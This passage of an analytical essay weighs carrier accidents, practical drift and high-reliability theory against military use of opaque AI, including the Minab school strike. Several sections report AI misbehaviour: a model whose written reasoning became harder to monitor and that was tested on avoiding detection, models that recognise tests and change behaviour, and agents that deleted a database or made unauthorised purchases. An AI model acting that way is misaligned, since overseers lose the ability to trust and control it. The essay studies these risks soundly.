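One failure is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If aircraft made about 10,000 landings on the Truman, the top of the Berkeley group's range for a typical deployment, one loss is compatible with a true rate from one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. The investigators' findings about training are stronger evidence than the loss that something had gone wrong.

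### Accidents outside the Red Sea

On 28 September 2026, the arresting gear on USS Dwight D. Eisenhower failed while an EA-18G Growler electronic warfare jet was landing off Virginia. The two aviators ejected, and the jet sank. The ship was qualifying pilots after a long maintenance period that ended in April, and was not under attack.

Reports differ on how many people were injured. WHDH's *4 sailors injured after aviators eject while landing on US aircraft carrier* (2026), based on the Navy's first statement, gives four injured sailors and lists the two aviators separately. Ceder's *USS Dwight D. Eisenhower returns to port after aircraft mishap* (2026) gives eight injured, including the two aviators and six others, two more crew members than in the first statement. WTKR's *Navy*, a local television report, also gives eight, but describes them as sailors whom medical staff "evaluated", so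 some may not have been hurt.

The Navy has not announced a cause. If the cause was poor maintenance, the accident will resemble one in March 2016, when an arresting cable broke on the same ship during training off Virginia and injured eight sailors. Navy investigators blamed that accident on a maintenance step that sailors had missed. Both accidents show that this kind of equipment can fail without enemy action. The 2026 failure happened while the ship was rebuilding its working organization, a period when the Berkeley researchers would have expected more trouble.

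The 2026 war with Iran has provided less evidence so far. That spring the carrier USS Gerald R. Ford had to stop in Split, Croatia, for repairs after a laundry-room fire that the Navy classed as unrelated to combat. Ceder also reports 11 Class A accidents on ships at sea in fiscal 2026, a ten-year high, but that total does not separate wartime operations from routine ones. The Navy took almost a year to publish its investigation of the Gettysburg shootdown, so similar findings on any friendly-fire losses in the Iran war may not appear until 2027.

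### Practical drift

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15s patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear, and an AWACS radar aircraft was there to control the airspace. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an Army officer, tried to explain how this could happen in an operation that had run for three years without a serious accident.

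Snook's answer was what he called practical drift, the slow separation of what people do locally from what the written procedures require. It has four stages:

1. **Design.** In 1991 planners wrote rules for the worst case, in which many aircraft would meet in dangerous airspace. For example, fighters had to sweep the zone before anyone else entered it.
2. **Poor fit.** The worst case did not occur. Units worked separately on most days, and some of the rules seemed to get in the way.
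3. **Local adaptation.** Each unit adjusted the rules to suit its own work. Helicopters flew into the zone before the fighters arrived, stayed on the radio frequency meant for the flight there, and kept using the identification code for the area outside. The AWACS crews got used to leaving the helicopters alone.
4. **Failure.** On 14 April the units suddenly depended on one another, and each assumed that the others were following the original rules.

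The F-15 pilots found two aircraft, both Black Hawk helicopters, that were not supposed to be there. The pilots called on a frequency that the helicopters were not using, and the helicopters' transponders were set to the wrong code. Another identification mode should still have worked but mostly failed, and nobody fully established why. The pilots then flew past to look at the Black Hawks, which were carrying extra fuel tanks, and mistook them for Soviet-built Hinds. The wingman's reply meant only that he could see two helicopters, but the leader thought he was agreeing that they were Hinds. The AWACS controllers, some of whom had earlier seen the Black Hawks on their screens, did not intervene. The pilots fired their missiles about eight minutes after the first radar contact.

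Drift differs from carelessness because each adaptation made sense to the people who made it, and years of uneventful flights seemed to confirm their judgment. A clean record can therefore be misleading, since the same lack of accidents that produced it also allowed practices to change. Drift also fits the Berkeley researchers' belief that routine threatens reliability, but they relied on experienced crews to adapt rules sensibly, and Snook's case shows that a sensible adaptation in one unit can endanger another.

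Snook's idea of drift has the same weakness as heedful interrelating. Almost every organization departs from its written rules, so an investigator who looks for drift after an accident will find some. Snook studied one accident in depth and did not compare it with operations that drifted just as far without an accident. Drift would be a more useful warning if the services measured it before accidents happened, for instance by checking how often aircraft in a shared zone were on the required frequency.

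The Gettysburg shootdown has some of the same features. The watch expected IFF and Link 16 to be working, although both had been unreliable for weeks and the strike group had kept operating with the faults. That night, the cruiser's crew and the carrier's aircrews had different understandings of the plan. But the units over Iraq had grown apart over three years, whereas the Gettysburg and the air wing were still learning to work together and had too little shared practice to drift far from it.

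### What held up under fire

Ships defended themselves well in the Red Sea. Marine Corps Times reports that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times by the night of the shootdown. They had not hit a US warship. By the rule of three, 200 attacks without a hit put the chance of a hit below 1.5% per attack, with 95% confidence. The attacks were not independent or equally difficult, and some of the weapons would have missed anyway, but crews intercepted many of them at short notice and had to keep doing so for months.

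However, the goals of stopping missiles and sparing friendly aircraft can conflict, so an assessment of reliability should count the two shots at returning jets as well as the intercepts. Patriot batteries had the same problem in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The 1991 Gulf War suggests a similar mixture. The coalition flew more than 100,000 sorties and lost about 40 fixed-wing aircraft in combat. An air force could not sustain that pace unless its maintenance, refuelling and planning held up. But the Pentagon found that friendly fire had killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, mostly in ground units. The reliability of air operations did not extend to coordination between units on the ground.

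The Truman's crew also did some things well. Helicopters rescued all four aviators who ejected, and flight operations resumed within hours of the failed landing. The crew had rehearsed these emergencies thoroughly, which fits the Berkeley group's account of crews switching to a practised division of duties.

Special-operations forces provide the most direct evidence that units can develop reliable habits for combat. In a 2017 article, Amy Fraher, Layla Branicki and Keith Grint studied US Navy SEALs as a high-reliability organization. They found that SEALs learn to be comfortable with uncertainty and chaos, and to treat failure as a normal part of learning. Other units might learn to treat failure the same way, but most could not copy the SEALs' selection and training. The SEALs reject most candidates and train small teams together for a long time before sending them to fight, while a cruiser's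 captain has to accept the sailors assigned to the ship. The study also describes how SEALs think and train but does not measure how often their operations go wrong. Elite units have friendly-fire accidents too. In 2004, soldiers from Pat Tillman's own Ranger platoon killed him in Afghanistan.

### Whether combat broke the practices

The Truman investigations describe problems that existed before each accident and others that the fighting added.

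| Accident | Problems already there | What combat added |
|---|---|---|
| Gettysburg shootdown | little joint training, faulty identification and data links | an early Houthi response, jets switched to new roles |
| Collision | captain left navigation to others, "just get it done" attitude | fatigue |
| Jet overboard | worn non-slip coating, poor links between bridge and hangar | the missile that made the ship turn |
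| Failed landing | untrained sailors, too few people, weak inspections | high tempo, tired crews |

The first column contains the more serious items. The decisions to hold two days of joint practice instead of ten, and to send a ship to sea with too few people trained on its arresting gear, were made in peacetime conditions. The enemy was directly involved in only the shootdown and the loss of the jet that rolled overboard. The failed landing came on the day President Trump announced a ceasefire with the Houthis (Gambrell, 2025, *Jet landing on USS Truman goes overboard, forcing pilots to eject*), although weeks of strikes had exhausted the crew by then.

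On this evidence, combat mostly exposed practices that had already lapsed or that the ships had never properly established. The shortened workup of the 1980s led to similar strain without any combat. But combat also caused lapses itself, because tired sailors skipped steps they might otherwise have taken.

Hindsight makes the earlier lapses look more decisive than they were. Investigators who know a jet was lost will look for missing training, but they would probably also find some on ships that lost nothing. More than 30 US warships fought in the campaign, and many had some of the same software defects, but only Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet. The Eisenhower's strike group fought the Houthis for much of a nine-month deployment in 2023 and 2024 without shooting one down. If its ships had trained together much longer beforehand than the Truman's, that would be evidence that preparation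 made the difference. If they had trained just as little, luck and the events of one night would explain more of what happened to the Truman.

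## Whether opaque AI meets the conditions that reliability depended on

The Navy knew how to do the training and inspections that lapsed on the Truman, but an armed force that adopts an opaque AI system may be unable to do some of them. The crews that ran carriers and reactors safely understood their technology, learned from small failures, had experts to defer to, practised for years on equipment that changed slowly, had independent backups, and could stop the work. AI makes each of these conditions harder to meet, in some uses much more than in others.

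Two writers applied the older accident theories to AI before today's models existed. One started from Perrow and the other from the Berkeley group.

### Scharre's argument

Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that weapons that choose and attack targets on their own will have normal accidents. He asks how much harm a failing system could do before a person can correct it.

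He compares four weapons that could all use the same software for recognizing enemy radars. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a pilot has chosen. A Harpy, a drone that destroys itself by diving into its target, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. A reusable drone could search for even longer but need a person's approval before each shot. Without that approval step, the same drone could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. The same software error would do much more damage in some of these weapons than in others. In Perrow's terms, the person who approves each shot loosens the coupling.

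The reactors Perrow studied had no enemy, but Scharre points out that an opponent can hack a weapon, feed it false data, or learn how it behaves and exploit that. Opposing systems can also interact in ways neither side foresaw, because each side keeps its algorithms secret. Trading programs interacted in a similar way in May 2010, when they helped to push the Dow Jones index down by nearly 10% in minutes. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too fast, but there is no equivalent way to halt a war.

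Rare errors also add up. A weapon that mistakes a friend for an enemy once in 10,000 encounters would make 200 such mistakes in a campaign with two million encounters. Scharre doubts that good organization can solve this problem. He does not consider armed forces as a whole to be high-reliability organizations, and he thinks it "effectively impossible" to apply SUBSAFE's standards to every autonomous weapon in every country.

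His argument has two weak points. He says accidents are inevitable over a long enough period, but *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) relays the objection that this hardly matters if the period is much longer than the system's life. The accident rate matters more, and the theory does not supply one. Scharre also assumed that the software does exactly what its programmers wrote. Trained networks often cope with situations for which nobody wrote a rule, so they may fail less often in unfamiliar conditions, but it is harder to predict when they will fail.

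### Dietterich's argument

Dietterich concludes that people and AI must together function as a high-reliability organization. For this, he wants AI systems to monitor their own behaviour, their human colleagues and their surroundings for anomalies. He wants designers to combine several different models, so that one model's error does not decide the outcome. The system should also detect when a problem is beyond its expertise and pass it to the right person.

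He uses face recognition to illustrate an unsuitable setting. At 15 public events, a South Wales Police system found 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91% of its alerts were wrong. An organization whose staff had time to check every alert could still use it well, but a lone officer with a body camera, facing someone she believes is armed, could not, even with identical software.

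Dietterich cites a later book by Scharre for the claim that the Navy adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after the Vincennes shot down an airliner. USS Gettysburg is an Aegis cruiser, so by 2024 those practices had either lapsed or were not enough. Either possibility is discouraging even for an armed force that passes Dietterich's test when it buys a system.

### Understanding the technology

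La Porte thought the organizations that the Berkeley group studied had nearly full technical knowledge of what they were doing. AI developers do not claim such knowledge. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, calls the behaviour of general-purpose models "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check what the model is doing. This reasoning gives only a partial picture, and it may be becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of its GPT-6 Astra model reports that Astra kept within its limits better than its predecessor, but that its written reasoning was less useful for monitoring. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, but a company has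 little reason to exaggerate a fault in its own product. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the model's reasoning.

According to Fortune (2026), some outside experts are more worried that other companies will copy and extend Astra's new design, called a looped Transformer, until people cannot follow a model's reasoning at all. Competitors might not copy the design, however.

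Designers can add software that explains a system's outputs. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a simulated household robot whose explanations of its own failures were about 90% accurate and helped inexperienced users correct them. But a wrong explanation can be worse than none. At Three Mile Island, two conflicting pressure gauges added to the operators' confusion. People also invent explanations. In experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated, the left hemisphere confidently gave false reasons for what the right had done.

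A crew can probably manage without tracing every output if it can predict when the system will fail. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) casts doubt on whether it can, arguing that people have little reason to trust a system that always remains partly unpredictable to them.

### Small failures that teach

A deck crew learns from a wrong setting because someone can find and correct the cause. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software, fail in a similarly regular way. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general research tasks and simulated customer service. They repeated each task five times, reworded the instructions, and made some of the agents' tools fail.

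The consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Over the two years, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable, and even the newest often succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others. Many handled a broken tool well but did poorly when someone reworded the request.

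An agent that always fails at a task is easier to manage than one that fails occasionally, because the crew learns not to use it for that task. If a failure does not recur when the task is run again, investigators have little to examine. NORAD had this problem in 1979, when nobody could reproduce the fault that put a simulated attack on its screens.

The tests are limited because the tasks were civilian and Rabanser and colleagues left out deliberate attacks, which matter most in war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports critical gaps in the reliability and safety of frontier models when testers attack them, and calls even the most advanced models "fundamentally unprepared" for high-stakes military use. The paper was written to argue for arms control, but its account of opacity matches what the developers say.

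Small failures may also be a poor guide to large ones. Williams and Yampolskiy note that changing a single pixel can make an image classifier give the wrong answer, so an input that causes an error that matters may look almost the same as one the system handles correctly. Tests can mislead as well. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour.

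AI developers are organizations too, and they may stop noticing small failures. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) compare AI companies with the organizations responsible for Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, and warn that a company can complete every safety process and still cause a disaster. Their comparison cases are all disasters, so the paper has the same weakness as Snook's study of drift.

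### Experts to defer to

On a carrier, an officer who doubts a setting can ask a chief who has worked with the equipment for 15 years. Nobody has that kind of knowledge of a new AI model, and its developers are usually not on the ship.

Dietterich hoped that the system itself would call for help when it needed it. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after every task how confident it was. Calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the success rate, has improved noticeably. Progress has been mixed on discrimination, which is whether the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Discrimination matters because an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help anyone decide which tasks to check.

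Errors also tend to cluster in situations that the training data covered poorly. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, models do worse in unfamiliar languages and cultural contexts. A force that trains at home and fights abroad would first encounter many of these errors in combat.

The best reply is that people can become experts on things they cannot explain. A dog handler cannot explain why her dog barks at one suitcase and ignores another, but after years with the dog she knows when to trust it. Operators could learn when to trust an AI system in the same way, provided that the system does not change.

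### Years of practice on a stable system

Carrier technology changed over decades, and Rickover preferred old reactor designs to new ones, but AI developers replace their models every few months. Retraining changes a model's weights, and nobody can tell from the new weights which behaviors have survived. An analyst who had learned to check the written reasoning of Astra's predecessor would have found that check less useful after the upgrade, even though the new model was better in most other ways. A clean record with one version is weaker evidence about the next, as with any software that changes.

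An armed force can refuse the upgrades and freeze a model. The crew can then learn how it behaves, and testers can combine results from month to month. But the enemy will change its vehicles, camouflage and tactics, and the model will meet more and more cases that its training did not cover. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time because a system's performance can decline even if the system does not change.

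The choice is easier where conditions change slowly. A model that recognizes faults in one type of engine can stay frozen for years if the engine doesn't change. A model that recognizes an enemy's drones may be out of date within months, so its crew will always be learning something new.

### Independent backups

A backup that shares the main system's faults adds little protection, as the false warnings of the nuclear age showed. Copies of one model share all its faults. The evidence on buying models from different companies is discouraging, though doing so ought to help.

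*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one public leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that continues, models will become less useful for checking one another as they improve.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of answers right, while the best single model got 90.5%. The weaker models in the vote explain only part of this gap. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

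*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors correlate at r, averaging them is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. Three models with r = 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and three people with r = 0.2 are worth about 2.1. The gap is probably smaller than this suggests. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation for everybody, and the human figures come from a different study.

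Some engineers still rely on repetition. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that runs the same step many times and takes the consensus, which the paper presents as a form of deference to expertise. This should remove the random slips that Rabanser and colleagues found, since a slip on one run is unlikely to recur on most others, but it cannot remove a mistake that every run makes.

Scharre sees people as the better safeguard here because, while one soldier may make a terrible mistake, thousands are very unlikely to make the same one. A network therefore needs a different kind of backup, such as a separate sensor, a simple fixed rule, or a person who assesses the situation independently. The Army's C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases, has two such backups. It automatically marks a no-fire zone around friendly aircraft, and a person then confirms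 each target.

### Authority to stop

A deck hand who halts a carrier landing has the authority to do so, protection from punishment, and a clear view of the problem. Armed forces can give the first two to anyone who works with AI, but a clear view of the problem is harder to provide. Engineers at Three Mile Island took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve was stuck open, although they could trace every pipe in the plant. A crew may need longer to notice that a network has begun to misclassify aircraft, because its wrong answers look as certain as its correct ones.

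Scharre separates weapons that wait for approval from weapons that fire unless a supervisor intervenes. Both kinds can hit the wrong target if the person misses the error, as happened in 2003 when a Patriot operator accepted the computer's wrong identification of the Tornado and approved the shot. But the first kind needs approval for each shot, while the second keeps firing until someone notices. Scharre also distinguishes crews who can physically switch a weapon off from those who supervise it remotely and depend on software that the same fault or hacker may have disabled. Rabanser and colleagues cite two AI agents that did things their users had not authorized, one by deleting a database and the other by making a purchase. These cases are another reason to put the switch where the software cannot reach it.

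### What AI could add

AI can also supply some of the reliability that crews lack. Software does not get tired, and fatigue contributed to several of the Truman's accidents. Software can also watch every reading at once. A fairly simple program, without an opaque model, might have warned the watch that Gettysburg's identification system was getting no replies from jets that other sensors had already identified as friendly.

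OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves other software for signs of misaligned behaviour, which is close to the constant self-checking that Dietterich asked for. He also proposed that AI should watch the human team for overconfidence and complacency, and have the power to halt operations. This would work only if false alarms were very rare. A carrier's crew would soon switch off software that halted flights twice a day for no reason, and a needless halt during an attack could be fatal.

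Another advantage is that software can run millions of simulated engagements a year, while a crew might practise a few hundred. Testers can also search deliberately for the inputs that do most harm. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an experiment that did this and exposed failures random testing would almost never have found. But a million simulated engagements without an error put the error rate below three in a million only for the simulated world. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, who warns that a battlefield will always vary more than the data used to build and test a system.

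Narrow systems have the strongest case for meeting these conditions. Horowitz and colleagues point out that systems built from fixed rules perform well in predictable settings and often badly in novel ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and note that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its limits. An armed force that followed Rickover's example would sometimes choose a more consistent model over one with a higher test score.

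*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) proposes building the habits of high-reliability organizations into AI agents. That might make them better at reporting faults and handing over work, but it would not make their errors independent or their reasoning visible.

### Three uses with different coupling

How much these strains matter depends on how long people have to catch an error before it does harm.

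| | Logistics planner | Target-ranking aid | Automatic air-defence mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to catch an error** | hours or days | minutes or hours, if commanders allow it | seconds |
| **Whether errors come to light** | usually, when supplies fail to arrive | often not | sometimes, after the missile has hit |
| **Available backup** | planners and units' own records | analysts with the original data | other sensors and identification signals |
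| **Who can stop it** | almost anyone involved | the reviewer | the crew, mainly by not switching it on |

Military organizations can tolerate a good deal of opacity in logistics planning software, because people can catch its mistakes. Those mistakes will be common in long plans. If each of 50 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, the whole plan will be free of errors only about 60% of the time. But a human planner who sees a tanker assigned to two places at once can correct it, and the crews who work with the plans will learn which mistakes to expect. The risk rises if the software starts to send out orders that nobody has read. Rabanser and colleagues make the same distinction for civilian agents, where one that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own.

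A target-ranking aid lies in between. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that an opaque system for identifying objects is tolerable when a person must decide what happens next, because she can stop an error from becoming a tragedy. The same system inside an autonomous weapon could attack the wrong target before anyone knew of the error. But the person can prevent the tragedy only if she has time and does not simply accept the machine's answer out of automation bias. Commanders can therefore tighten or loosen the coupling by changing how many targets each reviewer must handle, without changing the software.

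Ranking also hides one kind of error. If the software puts a real missile launcher at the bottom of the list, nobody looks at it or learns of the mistake. A headquarters could find such errors by having analysts assess a random sample of objects without seeing the rankings, then comparing their answers with the software's.

Some developers draw a similar line. Anthropic's models already help the US military with planning and intelligence analysis, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that frontier AI is "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. He gave no error rates, so this is informed testimony rather than a measurement.

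Automatic air defence is the hardest case, since the crew cannot consider each shot and delay may kill them. The Army has responded by limiting the automation. According to Brookings, Patriot crews may now engage aircraft only in manual mode, but typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. The rule is sensible, but it depends on the computer distinguishing aircraft from missiles. In 2003 a Patriot battery mistook a friendly Tornado jet for an anti-radiation missile, and the same mistake today could still lead a crew to engage a friendly jet in automatic mode.

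An opaque classifier would have to be extremely accurate to do this job. In the first 30 days of the 2003 war, there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If the classifier recognized every missile, and a commander wanted 99% of the objects it labeled as missiles to be real ones, it could mistake a friendly flight for a missile only about once in 400,000 flights. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 1.2 million friendly flights without an error, almost 30 times as many as the coalition flew in those 30 days. Simulation could provide that many flights, but they would have to include the broken transponders and radar interference that caused the errors in 2003, and retraining the classifier would mean running most of the tests again.

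## How armed forces have adopted AI so far

In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used AI mostly to sort intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes, and people approved the strikes. On 28 February, the first day, they hit more than 1,000 targets. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites reporting that this was ten times as many as the military could process before it had the Maven Smart System, its main targeting software. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer later swore in a court filing that a version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. If he meant the first four days of the war, the daily pace fell by about two-thirds after the first day. Planners had probably prepared much of the first day's target list before the war, so the software may not account for all of the speed.

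One of the first day's targets was a school.

### The strike on the Minab school

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 people killed, 120 of them children. Bloomberg reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children.

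The school's land had once been part of the base. The table compares what satellite images showed with the information in US files. It draws on findings by Amnesty, CNN and Bloomberg, as reported by Straight Arrow News, Military Times and NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*.

| Year | The site | US targeting records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | a single compound | IRGC facility |
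| 2016–17 | walls and a separate entrance divide the school from the base | unchanged |
| 2018 | a football pitch and brightly painted walls | unchanged |
| 2019 | no reported change | an analyst notes the changes, but in a tool with no link to the main database |
| 2026 | a working school with its own website | still an IRGC facility |

The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. An image that old would date from about 2019, after the walls and the pitch appeared, so either the image was older or somebody misread it.

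CNN's sources said that the targeting system marked some Iranian records as out of date and that senior commanders approved strikes based on them anyway, for "expediency". It is not clear whether the school's record was marked, but two sources said the commanders' decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

### Two accounts of the cause

Within three weeks, former officials were telling journalists that AI was not to blame. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports their view that analysts missed the changes in the imagery and failed to add the school to the database. The base was a "deliberate" target, meaning one chosen in advance, whereas AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. Military lawyers review the list of deliberate targets, and people check each one again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they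 notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images, but Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked. He thinks AI probably would not have made this mistake, since a simple internet search might have found the school.

In September Bloomberg published a different account, drawn from more than two dozen current and former officials. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Pentagon investigators had concluded that outdated intelligence and heavy dependence on AI contributed to the strike. Officials also pointed to cuts in civilian-protection staff. Some people at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was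 no evidence its software was at fault.

The accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Both start from an outdated record made by people, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that no available reporting shows an AI system deciding to attack the school. They differ over whether reliance on Maven removed a check. Bloomberg's version is plausible because it matches the cockpit experiments on automation bias. Bloomberg also had more sources, who knew more by the time of its report. But both accounts rest largely on anonymous sources, some of whom may want to protect a service, a programme or their own reputation.

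### What the Pentagon has not published

Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to KEYT. An official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures going back years. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Defense Secretary Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the elections, although officials said it had been nearly complete for several months. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing.

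The delay is not extraordinary. After a US aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, the military took almost seven months to release its investigation. It released about 3,000 pages in that case, with parts blacked out, but the Pentagon has not said how much of the Minab report it will publish. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would try to compel the report's release.

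Until then, outsiders cannot know how many of the first day's targets had out-of-date records, how long anyone spent reviewing the school, or whether Maven had ranked it. These facts also matter in judging whether the strike was lawful. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, and a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

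The Pentagon publishes some figures on civilian deaths, but its total for 2025 leaves out airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). The gap is worse for AI. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) reports that when people asked about civilian deaths in Iraq in 2024, the department replied that it could not determine whether it had used AI in the strikes. Hehir is campaigning for tighter limits, but if she is right, the military had no way to compare its errors with and without AI.

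### How the theories fit Minab

Perrow's theory appears to fit. The lawyers, the final reviewers and Maven's users apparently all relied on the same record, so the reviews before the strike were less independent than they looked, and one error got past them all. Sagan found this kind of common-mode failure in nuclear warning. The rush to finish the target list also left less slack.

However, Perrow excludes accidents that involve large and avoidable mistakes, and overriding a warning is probably one. The tight coupling was also a choice. Operators must respond to an overheating reactor immediately, but a building that had stood for a decade would still have been there on the third day of the war. According to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), analysts updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first. Planners could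 have struck the fixed sites last for the same reason.

The Berkeley group's principles describe the last days before the strike better. The analyst who knew most about the site wrote a note that never reached the people choosing targets. The military had also cut much of the staff whose job was to worry about such errors. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon built a programme to reduce civilian harm, which about 200 people once worked on, and then dissolved it, with cuts beginning in spring 2025. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, though officials later refilled a few of the posts.

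The commanders' decision to override the warnings is easier to understand if warnings were common. They may have been, since much of the intelligence on the opening targets was more than ten years old. Suppose 400 of 1,000 records carried a warning and five of those 400 records were wrong. A commander who checked a flagged record at random would find no error 79 times out of 80. By contrast, deck hands rarely signal to stop a landing, so people obey when they do.

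Ding's theory best explains why the error lasted so long. The main database, MIDB, is old, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes flaws in it and a delay in moving to its AI-based replacement, MARS. The tool that held the analyst's note was not connected to MIDB. Some users thought Maven would catch stale data, while its maker, Palantir, thought that was someone else's job. Closer contact between users and Palantir before the war should have exposed the misunderstanding. After the strike came to light, Palantir built tools to re-check the intelligence behind targets, which suggests that the problem was not technically hard.

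Changing one condition at a time gives a rough idea of how much each mattered.

| Change before the war | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| Analysts enter the 2019 note in the main database | the school comes off the list |
| Commanders hold back every target with an out-of-date record | the school is probably safe that day, along with many real military targets |
| Central Command keeps its ten-person civilian-harm team | uncertain, since ten people could check sites near schools in advance but not 1,000 targets in a day |
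| Planners use the same records without AI | the strike could still happen, unless slower work gave someone time to look |

Armed forces could make this mistake long before they had AI. In May 1999 a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had wrongly identified the building as a Yugoslav arms agency, and the military's databases did not show that the embassy had moved. An intelligence officer had doubts and telephoned colleagues, but nobody stopped the strike. At Minab, AI probably made matters worse by increasing the number of targets per reviewer and letting people believe something else was checking the data.

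### Rules, testing and the pressure for speed

The main US rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in 2023. It requires weapon designs to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Lyngaas notes that the directive was still in effect in 2026 and that "appropriate" is open to interpretation. Senior officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must review weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, both before formal development and before fielding. The directive exempts some weapons, including supervised systems that defend a ship or a base against sudden or massed attacks.

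The strictest American safeguard did not apply at Minab because Maven is not a weapon, and a Tomahawk does not need the review if a person has approved the coordinates it flies to, wherever they came from. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee wants to extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. One analyst called this a "big change".

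Testing is the other main safeguard. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983, oversees realistic tests of major systems and reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from more than 90 government employees to 46, arguing that it duplicated work elsewhere. The services run most of the tests themselves, so the cut does not necessarily mean that testing got worse, but it left fewer independent people to judge the results just as the military was buying more AI.

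Early results showed why people should judge the outputs of military AI systems. In tests, Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. In 2021, according to Military Times, an experimental Air Force system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. Current models are probably much better, so these figures are a poor guide to today's accuracy, but they show how far performance can fall when conditions change. Testing can also be dangerous. According to Hehir, a drone in a Navy trial escaped control for three minutes and capsized a tugboat, and the Coast Guard had to rescue the captain.

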